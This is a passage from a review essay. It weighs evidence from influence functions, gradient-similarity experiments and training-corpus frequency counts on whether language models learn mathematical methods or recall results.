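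The new mix did at least as well as the original on every test and doubled the 7B model's score on AIME 2024. But that test has only 30 problems, and the model went from 3 correct answers to 6, which could easily be chance. The gain on LiveCodeBench is also small, at 6 problems out of 400.

Kou and colleagues write that the opposite mix gave the worst results, but this is true only of MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. On AIME, the 7B model did better with the opposite mix than with the original in both years. The 14B model did equally well in 2024 and gained as much from either mix in 2025. If making the maths data either harder or easier improves AIME scores, the cause may be something other than difficulty, such as the change of problems itself, or the scores may be noisy.

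The test also changed the difficulty of the maths and the code together, so it can't show which change helped. It doesn't test whether code helps with maths, because both kinds of data stayed in the mix.

#### Sentences and tokens

Kou and colleagues also scored individual sentences in the reasoning traces by deleting each one from its training example and computing how much the example's influence changed. They paid particular attention to passages where the model looks for another solution after reaching the correct answer. In the trace they analysed, such passages contributed even more to the influence score than checking the answer did, though some researchers consider them a waste of tokens.

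They then used GPT-4o to cut all such passages from the training data and fine-tuned Qwen again. Its score fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH-500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. This test is better evidence than the score alone, and the loss of 17 problems on MATH-500 is larger than the differences in the reweighting test on that benchmark. Cutting the passages also made the traces shorter, so some of the drop may come from the model learning to stop sooner.

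For single tokens, they marked the top 5% of tokens in the 100 most influential examples. In maths traces, these were mostly words that connect steps, such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore", along with the opening "Okay, so I". In programming traces, they were headings, code markers and other syntax.

As with the Command R scores, the numbers in the calculations do not stand out, perhaps because the model is already nearly certain of most of them. The model would not have chosen words like "Wait" before fine-tuning. Qwen may therefore be learning to check its work or to write like DeepSeek-R1, and the scores are compatible with both.

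#### What fine-tuning data can show

Fine-tuning data have some advantages as evidence. Kou and colleagues could work with all 17,000 examples, rather than a sample that might leave out influential ones, and could retrain the model to check their conclusions. Neither was possible with the Command R models' pretraining data.

The model that Kou and colleagues fine-tuned had already learned most of its maths. They cite LIMO, a dataset whose few hundred examples were enough to bring out complex reasoning in a model. A few hundred solutions cannot teach algebra, geometry and number theory from nothing, so the model must be drawing on what it learned earlier. High influence in fine-tuning therefore identifies the examples that get a model to use its abilities, or to use them for longer, but it is much weaker evidence of where those abilities came from.

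The training data of a related Qwen model very probably included many MATH-500 problems. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also trained on those problems, some of its gains could come from fine-tuning that makes it easier to retrieve solutions it had already learned.

### Tracing a mechanism to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced a component of a model, rather than an answer, to training data. They replaced the answer's log-probability in the influence formula with a measure of how well the component performs its function, and computed gradients only for that component's parameters. Their main example is the *induction head*, a part of an attention layer that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

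The study used the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, whose training data and training order are public. It scored the influence of every training sample from the period in which the induction heads form, then repeated this part of training with samples left out or added. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, and adding extra copies of them made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or adding the same number of random samples made almost no difference.

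This experiment changed pretraining data and measured the effect on the model, which the Command R study did not do. It also covered the attention layers, which Ruis and colleagues had to leave out. The results support the idea that influence scores can identify pretraining data that matter for a general ability, at least in very small models.

The influential samples were highly repetitive texts, such as XML files, LaTeX source, database entries and even strings of meaningless characters, rather than explanations of how to copy. A reader who didn't know what induction heads do would probably have dismissed them as noise. So the documents from which a model learns a mathematical method need not look like lessons in it. The apparently irrelevant documents in the 35B Command R model's rankings may be errors, but Chen and colleagues' findings are a reason not to assume so.

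The heads also did not depend on any particular sample. They eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential samples, and they kept developing even when Chen and colleagues temporarily blocked learning from 95% of the samples. Influential samples from one stage of training were also effective at another. These results would be expected if a model learns the ability from many interchangeable texts, as the learned-method account supposes for maths.

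Influence also carried over between models. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from the 14M model's influential samples and write programs that generate new text with these patterns. Adding this text to the 160M model's training data raised its induction score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on the 160M model's own influential samples raised it only to 0.521. In the Command R study, however, the two models' influence scores hardly correlated, even for identical questions. The two results aren't in direct conflict, because copying a repeated pattern is much simpler than finding a slope, and the generated text only had to share a pattern with the influential samples.

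Slope questions do involve some copying, since the coordinates in the question have to go into the formula. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They also computed scores for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but only inspected the top samples because retraining these models would have cost too much.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions another method of this kind, which traces concepts inside a model to the training data. The survey lists errors that build up over training, differences between training runs, and the computation needed for large models as unsolved problems. Differences between runs make the question of recall especially hard to answer, because two models trained on the same documents might learn to do the same sum in different ways.

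### Capability provenance

Matlin and colleagues use the term *capability provenance* for the study of how an ability depends on the data and training conditions that produced it. In an earlier study from 2026, they compared what a model's performance on social and technical tests depends on. They used *targeted unlearning*, in which researchers train a finished model further to suppress selected material and then measure which abilities get worse. They report that the patterns of dependence differed between the two kinds of test.

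Unlearning does not require repeating pretraining, so it is attractive for large models. If suppressing worked examples damaged a model's arithmetic and suppressing lists of sums did not, that would be evidence that the model had learned a method. But Matlin and colleagues warn that unlearning is an imperfect substitute for training without the data. Suppressed abilities can return when the model trains on unrelated facts, which means that unlearning had only hidden them. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge. A model that got worse at arithmetic might have lost the method, or only the ability to express it.

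Coalson and others studied toxic language by training a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens and scoring the documents with EK-FAC. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxic output by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at ordinary text. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and others penalized small groups of tokens instead of whole documents, toxic output fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level. The Command R scores are also for whole documents, so they could mix up causes in the same way.

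### Whether anyone has repeated the Command R study

A limited literature search found no study that uses influence functions to repeat the comparison between factual and maths questions on a model with an open pretraining corpus, such as OLMo or Pythia, but one may exist. Studies that count phrases in open corpora have made related comparisons, but they measure how often text occurs, not how it affects the model.

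The closest attempt is a by-product of Chang and colleagues' work on tracing facts. They also traced 1,492 word problems and 2,000 simple sums, such as "5+5=", through their whole open corpus. The influential passages generally contained arithmetic or similar word problems. But their 8B model got only 9.7% of the sums and 1.6% of the word problems right, because it was trained only on ordinary web pages. They therefore traced the correct answers, most of which the model would not have given. Passages that make a correct answer more likely in a model that can't add are not evidence of how a competent model adds. Matlin and colleagues make the general point that there is little for attribution to trace when a model's accuracy is near chance.

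OLMo 2 would be a better candidate, since its corpus is public and its larger models can do simple arithmetic. That corpus is far larger than the one Chang and colleagues processed, so researchers would need either much more computation or a sample, which would raise the same doubts about missing documents. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran a training experiment with the 1B version of OLMo 2 instead of tracing existing answers. It replaced 0.09% of the training data with maths problems and then tested what the model could solve.

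## Whether influence scores reflect method or format

Repeating the Command R study on an open model would not settle whether influence scores reflect method or format. Texts that use the same method usually also share a layout, and the Command R results don't separate the two. Even accurate scores could therefore be weak evidence of a shared method. The scores could also be inaccurate, and researchers have tested both possibilities.

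### Varying the task and the format separately

People who use gradients to choose training data disagree about what gradients capture. The LESS paper says its method for selecting fine-tuning examples "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the reasoning skills a task needs. Other researchers reported that the format of the answer dominates fine-tuning gradients. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks can't settle the question. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, mostly use multiple choice, so gradients would match the same examples whether they followed knowledge or format.

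They therefore took the questions from five benchmarks and rewrote the answers to each in seven formats. The benchmarks were TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about a passage), GSM8K (school word problems), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CRUXEval (predicting what a program returns). The formats fall into three classes:

| Class | Formats | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a statement | True/False, Yes/No | True |
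| Choosing one of four options | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d | B |
| Structured data | JSON | {"answer": "Paris"} |

This gives 35 datasets, so some pairs differ only in task and others only in format. For 64 examples from each dataset, Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer, without the question. For every two datasets, they then averaged the cosine between gradients over all 4,096 pairs of examples with one from each. A cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They left out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and back, so that two datasets could not align just because their answers use the same letters.

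Gradients also vary among the examples within a dataset, and this noise pulls the averages towards zero. To correct for this, the researchers divided each average by the geometric mean of the average cosines within the two datasets. For instance, if the average cosine is 0.08 between two datasets and 0.2 within each, the corrected value is 0.4.

After this correction, pairs of datasets from the same class but with different tasks and formats had a cosine of about 0.4. Pairs with the same questions and formats but from different classes had a cosine of about 0, no higher than for the 280 pairs that shared neither task nor class. On average, the gradient for a word problem answered with "B" resembled the gradient for a trivia question answered with "3" more than the gradient for the same word problem answered with "Yes".

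The pattern appeared at ten points in the pretraining of an OLMo model, from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and at ten points in the pretraining of a Pythia model, so it is not a side effect of training models to follow instructions. It persisted through OLMo's fine-tuning and reinforcement of preferred answers, and also appeared in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models.

### What LESS selected

LESS compares the gradients of candidate examples with those of target-task examples and keeps the 5% of candidates that match best. Its developers published the examples it selected for three targets from a pool of about 270,000, which contained none of the target benchmarks. Kim and colleagues sorted the selected examples by answer format and compared each format's share of the selection with its share of the pool. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

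| Target | Its own answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Implied share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | Letters | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
| BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TydiQA, questions about a passage | Short answers | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

For every target, LESS favoured the target's own format more than any other, but format didn't decide everything. LESS kept 5% of the pool, so a 3.7-fold over-representation means that it selected only about 18% of the available examples with letter answers. Long answers fell to a fifth of their pool share in the MMLU selection, so most of that selection must have been short answers of other kinds. Kim and colleagues did not sort the examples by subject or skill, so they can't rule out that content also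 played a part.

The figure for BBH is the least certain. The program that sorted the answers recognized step-by-step reasoning by marker words and classified many worked solutions as ordinary long answers. When Kim and colleagues counted every example from the pool's reasoning dataset as step-by-step reasoning, the over-representation fell from 2.4 to 1.7.

Selecting examples in the right format often raises a model's score on a benchmark, and LESS may work partly for this reason. The objection is only to interpreting high gradient similarity as a sign of a shared skill.

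### How far the result reaches

The answers in this experiment are too short to contain a method. A GSM8K problem ends in "B", and the text whose loss Kim and colleagues measured doesn't include the steps that solve it. The Command R answers spell out the steps, so their gradients depend on sentences such as the definition of a slope, which are as much a part of the method as of the layout. Two slope answers with quite different layouts might align well because both contain the formula. The experiment shows that a shared task does not align gradients by itself, but it doesn't test whether a shared written procedure would.

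Kim and colleagues also compared raw gradients, whereas the Command R scores involve the inverse curvature, H⁻¹. The influence formula shows what difference this makes. Take two queries with gradients ∇f₁ and ∇f₂, and let C be the covariance of the document gradients. The covariance of the two queries' scores over all documents is then

∇f₁ · H⁻¹ C H⁻¹ ∇f₂

C and H both describe how strongly the training data constrain each direction in the parameters. If they are roughly proportional, the correlation between the two lists of scores is approximately

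(∇f₁ · H⁻¹ ∇f₂) / √[(∇f₁ · H⁻¹ ∇f₁) × (∇f₂ · H⁻¹ ∇f₂)]

Without the inverse curvature H⁻¹, this is the ordinary cosine that Kim and colleagues measured. H⁻¹ changes how much each direction counts. Suppose two answers with the same layout and opposite methods have gradients (3, 1) and (3, -1), where the first number stands for layout and the second for method. Their raw cosine is (9 - 1)/10 = 0.8. If the curvature is 9 along the layout direction and 1 along the method direction, the inner product becomes 9/9 - 1/1 = 0, so the correlation is also 0. If the curvatures are swapped, the correlation is 0.98.

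Layout habits, such as starting a new line for each step, occur throughout a web-scale corpus, so the curvature along their directions may well be high. If so, the Command R scores would give layout less weight than a raw cosine does. This is a guess, because Kim and colleagues did not repeat their comparison using EK-FAC.

Kim and colleagues cite the Command R study as the closest evidence for the view that gradients capture something more abstract than form. They also acknowledge that similarity between fine-tuning examples is a separate matter from the influence of pretraining documents. Their result is therefore a good reason to test the Command R claim, but much weaker evidence that it is false.

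### A crossed test for the Command R claim

With a design like that of Kim and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues could separate method from layout. The model would solve slope problems in several layouts, such as numbered steps, a single paragraph, a table and a short Python program. It would also answer questions that need a different method in each of these layouts. Finding the midpoint between two points would be a suitable choice, because the question can use the same coordinates. The two accounts would predict different correlations between the lists of document scores:

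| Pair of answers | If the scores follow method | If the scores follow layout |
|---|---|---|
| Two slopes, both in numbered steps | High | High |
| A slope in numbered steps and a slope in Python | High | Low |
| A slope and a midpoint, both in numbered steps | Low | High |
| A slope in numbered steps and a midpoint in Python | Low | Low |

The second and third rows would decide the matter. If both came out in between, their sizes would show how much each factor contributes.

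Vocabulary would need a separate check, because the word "slope" and expressions like y2 - y1 occur in any layout. Researchers could score an answer that divides the run by the rise but is otherwise unchanged. If documents had nearly the same influence on the correct and inverted answers, the scores would reflect the vocabulary of slopes rather than the method for finding one. The comparison would have to account for the model assigning the inverted answer a lower probability, which would make its digits contribute more to the gradient than those of a correct answer.

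The design is feasible because five questions for each combination of four methods and four layouts make 80 queries, as many as in the main set of the Command R study. A preliminary version needs no documents, because the approximate correlation above depends only on the query gradients and the curvature.

Some of the influential documents in the Command R evidence calculate a slope in code, while the models answered in sentences and equations. Line breaks and connecting phrases can't explain why a JavaScript function ranked among the top 100 documents for such an answer. The function and the answer do share symbols, so the match could reflect either a shared procedure or shared notation.

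### Whether the scores predict retraining

Everything so far assumes that influence scores correctly estimate changes in log-probability. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested this assumption on image classifiers and other small networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They removed one training example at a time, continued training from the finished parameters, and compared the actual change in a test example's loss with the change that influence functions predicted. Their main measure of agreement was Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two lists.

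In a tiny network that classifies irises by their measurements, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks were trained with weight decay. For the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 in ResNet-50, which is far deeper and has about 25 million. For an image with a typical loss, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.19.

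The largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images. The correlation was below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. They doubted whether retraining was a reliable check at this scale, since removing one image in 1.2 million may change the model too little to measure. When they trained the model for two more passes on all the images, the loss for one of the test images fell by 0.679, a change that can easily hide the effect of removing one image.

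#### The changed question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining to five sources. Retraining from scratch can end in a different solution from the finished model's, even on the same data, while an influence function describes only the neighbourhood of the finished model's solution. The damping term keeps the estimated parameters close to the finished ones, which retraining does not do. A model that had not converged also keeps improving during the extra training, for reasons unrelated to the missing example. The other two sources are errors in the calculation, from replacing a curve with a straight line and from approximating the inverse curvature.

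The two errors in the calculation were much smaller than the other three sources. To confirm this, the researchers compared influence scores with the proximal Bregman response, the modified objective that Grosse and colleagues later used to justify EK-FAC. The table gives Spearman correlations for networks trained on MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
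|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | -0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | -0.07 | -0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | -0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each network was tested with only 20 removals, and with so few, unrelated lists often have correlations of 0.2 or more in either direction. The individual values in the middle columns therefore mean little, but the contrast with the last column is large. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question, rather than being fragile. They found the same division of the error in a small transformer trained on text, where the largest part came from the model not having converged.

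This is a good defence of influence functions as a tool for examining a finished model. It rests on the argument that uses such as finding mislabelled examples do not require exact agreement with retraining. But the Command R claim is about how models learn to reason during pretraining. The scores describe small adjustments to a finished model, which is still a drawback for that purpose.

Newer results also make the original uses look less secure. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) tested gradient-based attribution on finding mislabelled examples and planted backdoors, which are examples inserted to make a model misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. The method did no better than ranking examples by the size of their gradients, or by how similar the model's internal representations of them were.

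#### Removing one document or many

Basu and colleagues suggested measuring the effect of removing a group of examples, since a larger change is easier to distinguish from noise. But Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation gets sharply worse as more examples are removed. Removing one document may therefore be too noisy a test to detect anything, but removing many may make the approximation inaccurate.

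Researchers often remove random subsets instead and compute the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and observed effects. Random differences between training runs limit how high this score can go, even for a perfect method. For a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and a set of film-review sentences, Nautival found this limit so low that no method could be distinguished from it. A low score in such a setting doesn't show that a method is bad, and comparing scores can't show which method is best.

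Ruis and colleagues' removal tests on DROP and RACE also provide evidence about format. Every RACE question is multiple choice, so if influence scores reflected only the broad answer format, all the examples would have scored about the same, and removing the highest-scoring ones would have done no more harm than removing examples at random. It did more harm, though the difference was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The evidence from DROP is clearer, but its answers include both numbers and names, so the scores might partly have selected examples with the right type of answer.

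#### Following the whole course of training

*Trajectory methods* follow a document's effect through each later training step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked these methods against an exact test. They left one example out of a single training step, replayed the later steps with the same data, and measured the change in loss on a validation example.

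Existing formulas assumed stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient. Most developers of language models use AdamW, which also takes earlier gradients into account and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared the two by their Spearman correlation with the exact test:

| Model and training | Learning rate | Old formula | AdamW formula |
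|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2, same data | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, same data | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Small image network on MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |

The new formula was better in every case, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the learning rate, because larger steps take the parameters further from the point where the approximation holds. The errors also add up over the remaining steps. Near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked examples within a step almost perfectly, but its rankings got worse the earlier the step was.

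Trajectory methods have worked over short spans of training, but a document seen early in pretraining has an enormous number of steps after it. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that attribution over a full training run failed validation, while attribution over short windows passed. This failure doesn't apply directly to the Command R scores, because EK-FAC does not follow the training path. But it means that running a trajectory method over all of pretraining would not be a dependable way to check those scores.

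### Whether different methods agree

If several attribution methods picked out the same documents for a maths answer, their individual weaknesses would matter less. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Four used gradients, three used a model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models and three used shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 random training documents in each of the 35 cases.

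Full rankings from different kinds of method showed little correlation, and those from gradient-based and embedding-based methods showed almost none. One method's scores were also used to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy exceeded 0.75 only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 0.65 only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on embeddings.

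Even gradient methods can disagree with one another. One of them used an approximate inverse curvature, as the Command R scores do, though it did not use EK-FAC. Its full rankings barely correlated with those of the plain gradient methods, although it often agreed with them on which of two documents mattered more. On a general instruction dataset, its agreement with another gradient method was only 0.56, close to chance. The choice between EK-FAC and TracIn can therefore change the list of documents considerably, so it matters that EK-FAC did better in Ruis and colleagues' removal tests.

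Schoenegger and Roth also read the five nearest neighbours that four of the methods gave for selected examples. On the maths dataset, the neighbours tended to share the example's structure, such as dividing the problem into steps, or its style of prompt. In one case, the neighbours chosen by gradients all broke the problem into subproblems, as the example did, while those chosen by the model's internal states did not. Breaking a problem into parts is both a format and a general method for solving problems, so these neighbours fit both interpretations of the Command R scores.

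A ranking can be poor overall and still have the right documents at the top. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that TRAK, a popular method that simplifies influence functions for speed, can produce a ranking quite different from the true one but still reliably identifies the most influential examples. Basu and colleagues found a similar pattern with their smallest MNIST network, where the scores predicted the results of retraining well for the 100 highest-ranked training images and poorly for images near the 30th percentile.

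If the same holds for language models, the Command R lists of top documents are more reliable than the correlations between questions, which also depend on the scores of millions of lower-ranked documents. The slope formulas in those lists would then be better evidence for a learned method than the correlations of 0.9. But ResNet-50's scores matched the results of retraining poorly even among its 40 highest-ranked images, and the Command R models are hundreds of times larger.

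## Evidence from counting text in training corpora

Counting text avoids the approximations and sampling that weaken many influence studies. If a corpus is public, a program can count how often a number, a phrase or a sum with its answer occurs in all of it. Researchers can then check whether a model does better on questions whose parts occur often. A correlation wouldn't show that the counted text affected the model, because whatever makes a sum common in text may also make it easy.

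In 2020, the developers of GPT-3 found few exact phrases of the form "NUM1 + NUM2 =" in its training data and argued that its arithmetic probably did not come from memorization. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) instead counted the numbers themselves and came to doubt that such models were reasoning.

### Common numbers and rare numbers

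Razeghi and colleagues tested three models from the research group EleutherAI, with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English text. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often each pair of numbers appeared within five words of each other. They then asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", usually after a few solved examples. The first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50.

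They measured the effect of frequency by subtracting accuracy on the least frequent 10% of numbers from accuracy on the most frequent 10%. The table gives this gap in percentage points for GPT-J, the largest model, with two solved examples in the prompt. The last two columns rank questions by how often two numbers occur close together.

| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
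|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

The multiplication gap was 77.6 points, so GPT-J answered at least 77.6% of questions correctly for the most common first numbers and at most 22.4% for the rarest. Yet even the rarest of these numbers occurs millions of times in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with 23 and 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. They make no causal claim and say they may have missed other explanations.

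Difficulty is an obvious alternative explanation. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, so 2 × 18 would probably be easier than 87 × 18 even for a model that had seen 2 and 87 equally often. The comparison between 23 and 24 largely avoids this problem, but it is a single pair chosen as an illustration. Difficulty could also explain why the gap grows when the ranking includes the second number or the answer. Ranking by the first number averages over all the second numbers, whereas ranking by pairs can put 2 × 3 in the top group and 87 × 43 in the bottom one.

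The gap also depends on how many mistakes a model makes. Given eight solved examples, GPT-J converted decades into years, which only requires adding a zero, with 99.6% accuracy and no gap. A model that gets everything right can't have a gap, whether it recalls the answers or calculates them, so the test can reveal little about newer models that rarely make mistakes on sums this small.

### Common tasks and likely answers

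McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, extended the idea from numbers to tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple procedure that works for any input. OpenAI has not published these models' training data, so McCoy and colleagues used two public corpora, the Pile and C4 (web text), to estimate how common some of the tasks are.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the simplest way to explain the cipher. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with every other shift.

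Other tasks came in a common and a rare version. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on four of them.

| Common version | Accuracy | Other version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort numbers in descending order | 80% |

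Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues chose inputs that gave both functions the same answers, the result was similar, with 44% for the conversion and 0% for the other function. The last row is a control. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

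GPT-4 probably didn't recall the decoded sentences whole, because it is very unlikely to have seen the same news sentences in code. It also hadn't learned the general method, which works as well for a shift of 2 as for a shift of 3. A fixed shift involves only 26 pairs of letters. GPT-4 may have memorized these pairs for the common shifts, along with frequent coded words such as "gur" for "the", and applied them one by one. Similarly, a model doing arithmetic could recall that 3 * 7 = 21 but have learned to evaluate brackets first.

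McCoy and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on how probable the correct answer is. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. They explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given the input is proportional to how well the output fits the input multiplied by how common the output is in general.

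GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 is much more common in text than 29. Suppose the letter count makes 29 twice as likely as 30, but 30 is five times as common. The odds are then 5 to 2 in favour of 30, the wrong answer. A model whose calculation left no uncertainty would not make this mistake, because every wrong answer would have zero probability.

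#### The same tests on a reasoning model

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that writes a long hidden reasoning trace before it answers. It scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five types of task they tried, including the linear functions, where GPT-4 had scored 0% on the rare version. It scored 100% on joining first letters and 99.9% on joining second letters.

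Some of the differences reappeared on harder examples. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview did substantially better at sorting alphabetically than in reverse. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and second-letter tasks than on the common ones, though its accuracy was almost the same. Accuracy on the cipher task still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

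McCoy and colleagues had asked the earlier models to answer without showing steps, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from o1-preview's training and how much from writing out the work. Applying the rare function to 328 in one step is hard, but 328 * 7 = 2296, 2296 / 5 = 459.2 and 459.2 + 31 = 490.2 are ordinary steps, and a model can split them further into sums with small, common numbers. In a limited literature search, we found no repeat of these tests on a model from 2025 or 2026.

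### Three explanations for an effect of frequency

A model's accuracy could depend on how common the numbers are because it recalls results and has seen common ones more often. It could also have learned a method and practised it more on common numbers. Or it could represent common numbers more precisely, which would help with any task that involves them. The table compares the expected results for two questions. Solving (83 - 46) * 67 takes the steps 83 - 46 = 37 and 37 * 67 = 2479.

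| Explanation | (7 - 4) * 7 | (83 - 46) * 67 | Count that should best predict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of results | Correct, because both results are common | Likely to fail at 37 * 67, perhaps with the result of another product | How often the finished sum occurs |
| A method with uneven practice | Correct | Often correct if the model writes out the steps, with some slips in carrying | How often similar calculations occur, with any result |
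| Imprecise representation of rare numbers | Correct | Errors in any task that involves the rarer numbers, including addition | How often each number occurs by itself |

All three explanations predict that the model will get the first question right more often than the second, so a gap in accuracy can't show which one is correct.

GPT-J's results are some evidence that imprecise representation of numbers is not the main cause. The addition questions used the same numbers as the multiplication questions, and GPT-J answered 88.2% of them correctly, so it evidently represented the numbers well enough to add them. Multiplication may need more precision, but its accuracy gap was more than four times as large as addition's.

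Newer work suggests that some errors come from how models represent numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy in reading numbers off the vectors that several open models use to represent them. But small deviations from the usual pattern in these vectors explained some of the models' arithmetic errors, and correcting the deviations improved accuracy. These results do not establish whether rarer numbers have less precise vectors.

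*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) compared frequent and infrequent numbers in text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for searching. Frequent numbers had no consistent advantage. However, these models don't calculate, and the researchers inferred frequency from the length of each number's vector instead of counting how often the number appeared.

How a model divides numbers into tokens can also affect its accuracy. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse (2024), who found that the pattern of a leading model's arithmetic errors depended on this division.

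A more decisive test would compare multiplication problems whose factors are equally common and equally hard to multiply, but whose full equations differ in frequency. Suppose 37 * 67 = 2479 occurred in a hundred times as many documents as 38 * 67 = 2546. If the model relied on recall, it should be more accurate on the first problem. Under the other two explanations, accuracy should be the same on both. The test would require a model weak enough to make mistakes and with a public training corpus.

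### Counting pairs of phrases

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) counted pairs of phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. They used Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, and some OLMo models. The tasks were trivia questions from TriviaQA, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, school word problems from GSM8K, and translation.

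To build the list of pairs, they paired every run of, for example, three words in a question with every run of three words in the answer. For trivia, they treated the whole answer as one phrase. A separate model converted each phrase into a vector, and they kept only pairs with similar vectors. They then counted the documents in the Pile that contain both phrases in each pair and dropped the pairs that never occur together.

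Dividing the count for a pair by the count for its question phrase estimates how often the answer phrase appears with the question phrase. For example, if 10,000 documents contained "tallest mountain in" and 6,000 of these also mentioned Mount Everest, the estimate would be 0.6. Wang and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare these estimates with the probabilities the model gave to the answer phrases. They call a high correlation *distributional memorization* and its opposite *distributional generalization*.

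Given a large enough model, results on all four tasks improved as the number of matching pairs in the corpus rose, though the trend for GSM8K was noisy. The correlation between the model's probabilities and the corpus differed much more between tasks:

| Task | Correlation with the corpus | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Significant, above 0.35 at its strongest | Rises |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly need knowledge | Significant, above 0.25 at its strongest | Falls |
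| MMLU, subjects that need calculation or logic | Weaker for three-word phrases, similar for five-word phrases | Falls |
| GSM8K | Not significant | The two rankings move further apart |
| Translation | Not significant | Larger models write more pairs that the corpus lacks |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorization for factual questions and more on generalization for reasoning. This matches the contrast that Ruis and colleagues found with influence scores. Wang and colleagues searched the whole corpus, so missing documents can't explain their result.

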